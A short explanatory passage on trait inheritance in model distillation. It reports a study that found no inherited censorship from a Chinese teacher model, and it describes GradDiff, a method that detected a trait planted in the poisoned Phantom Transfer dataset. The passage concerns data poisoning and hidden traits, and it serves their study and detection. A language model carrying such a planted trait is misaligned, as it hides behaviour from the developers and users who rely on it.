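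However, a student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's habits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects, but its students were no more censored than the American model they started from. CTGT, the company that ran the study, promotes its own finance model on the same page. The study also covers only narrow training data, and training on answers about a wider range of subjects might have passed on more of the teacher's habits.

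Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda developed GradDiff to identify traits that no single document shows. They tested it on Phantom Transfer, a dataset written by a teacher model, which has a clean version and a poisoned version with a planted trait. GradDiff identified the trait without a prior description of it. Reading the text is least effective for this kind of problem, but a planted trait with a clean dataset for comparison is easier to study than one a developer has unknowingly inherited from a teacher model.
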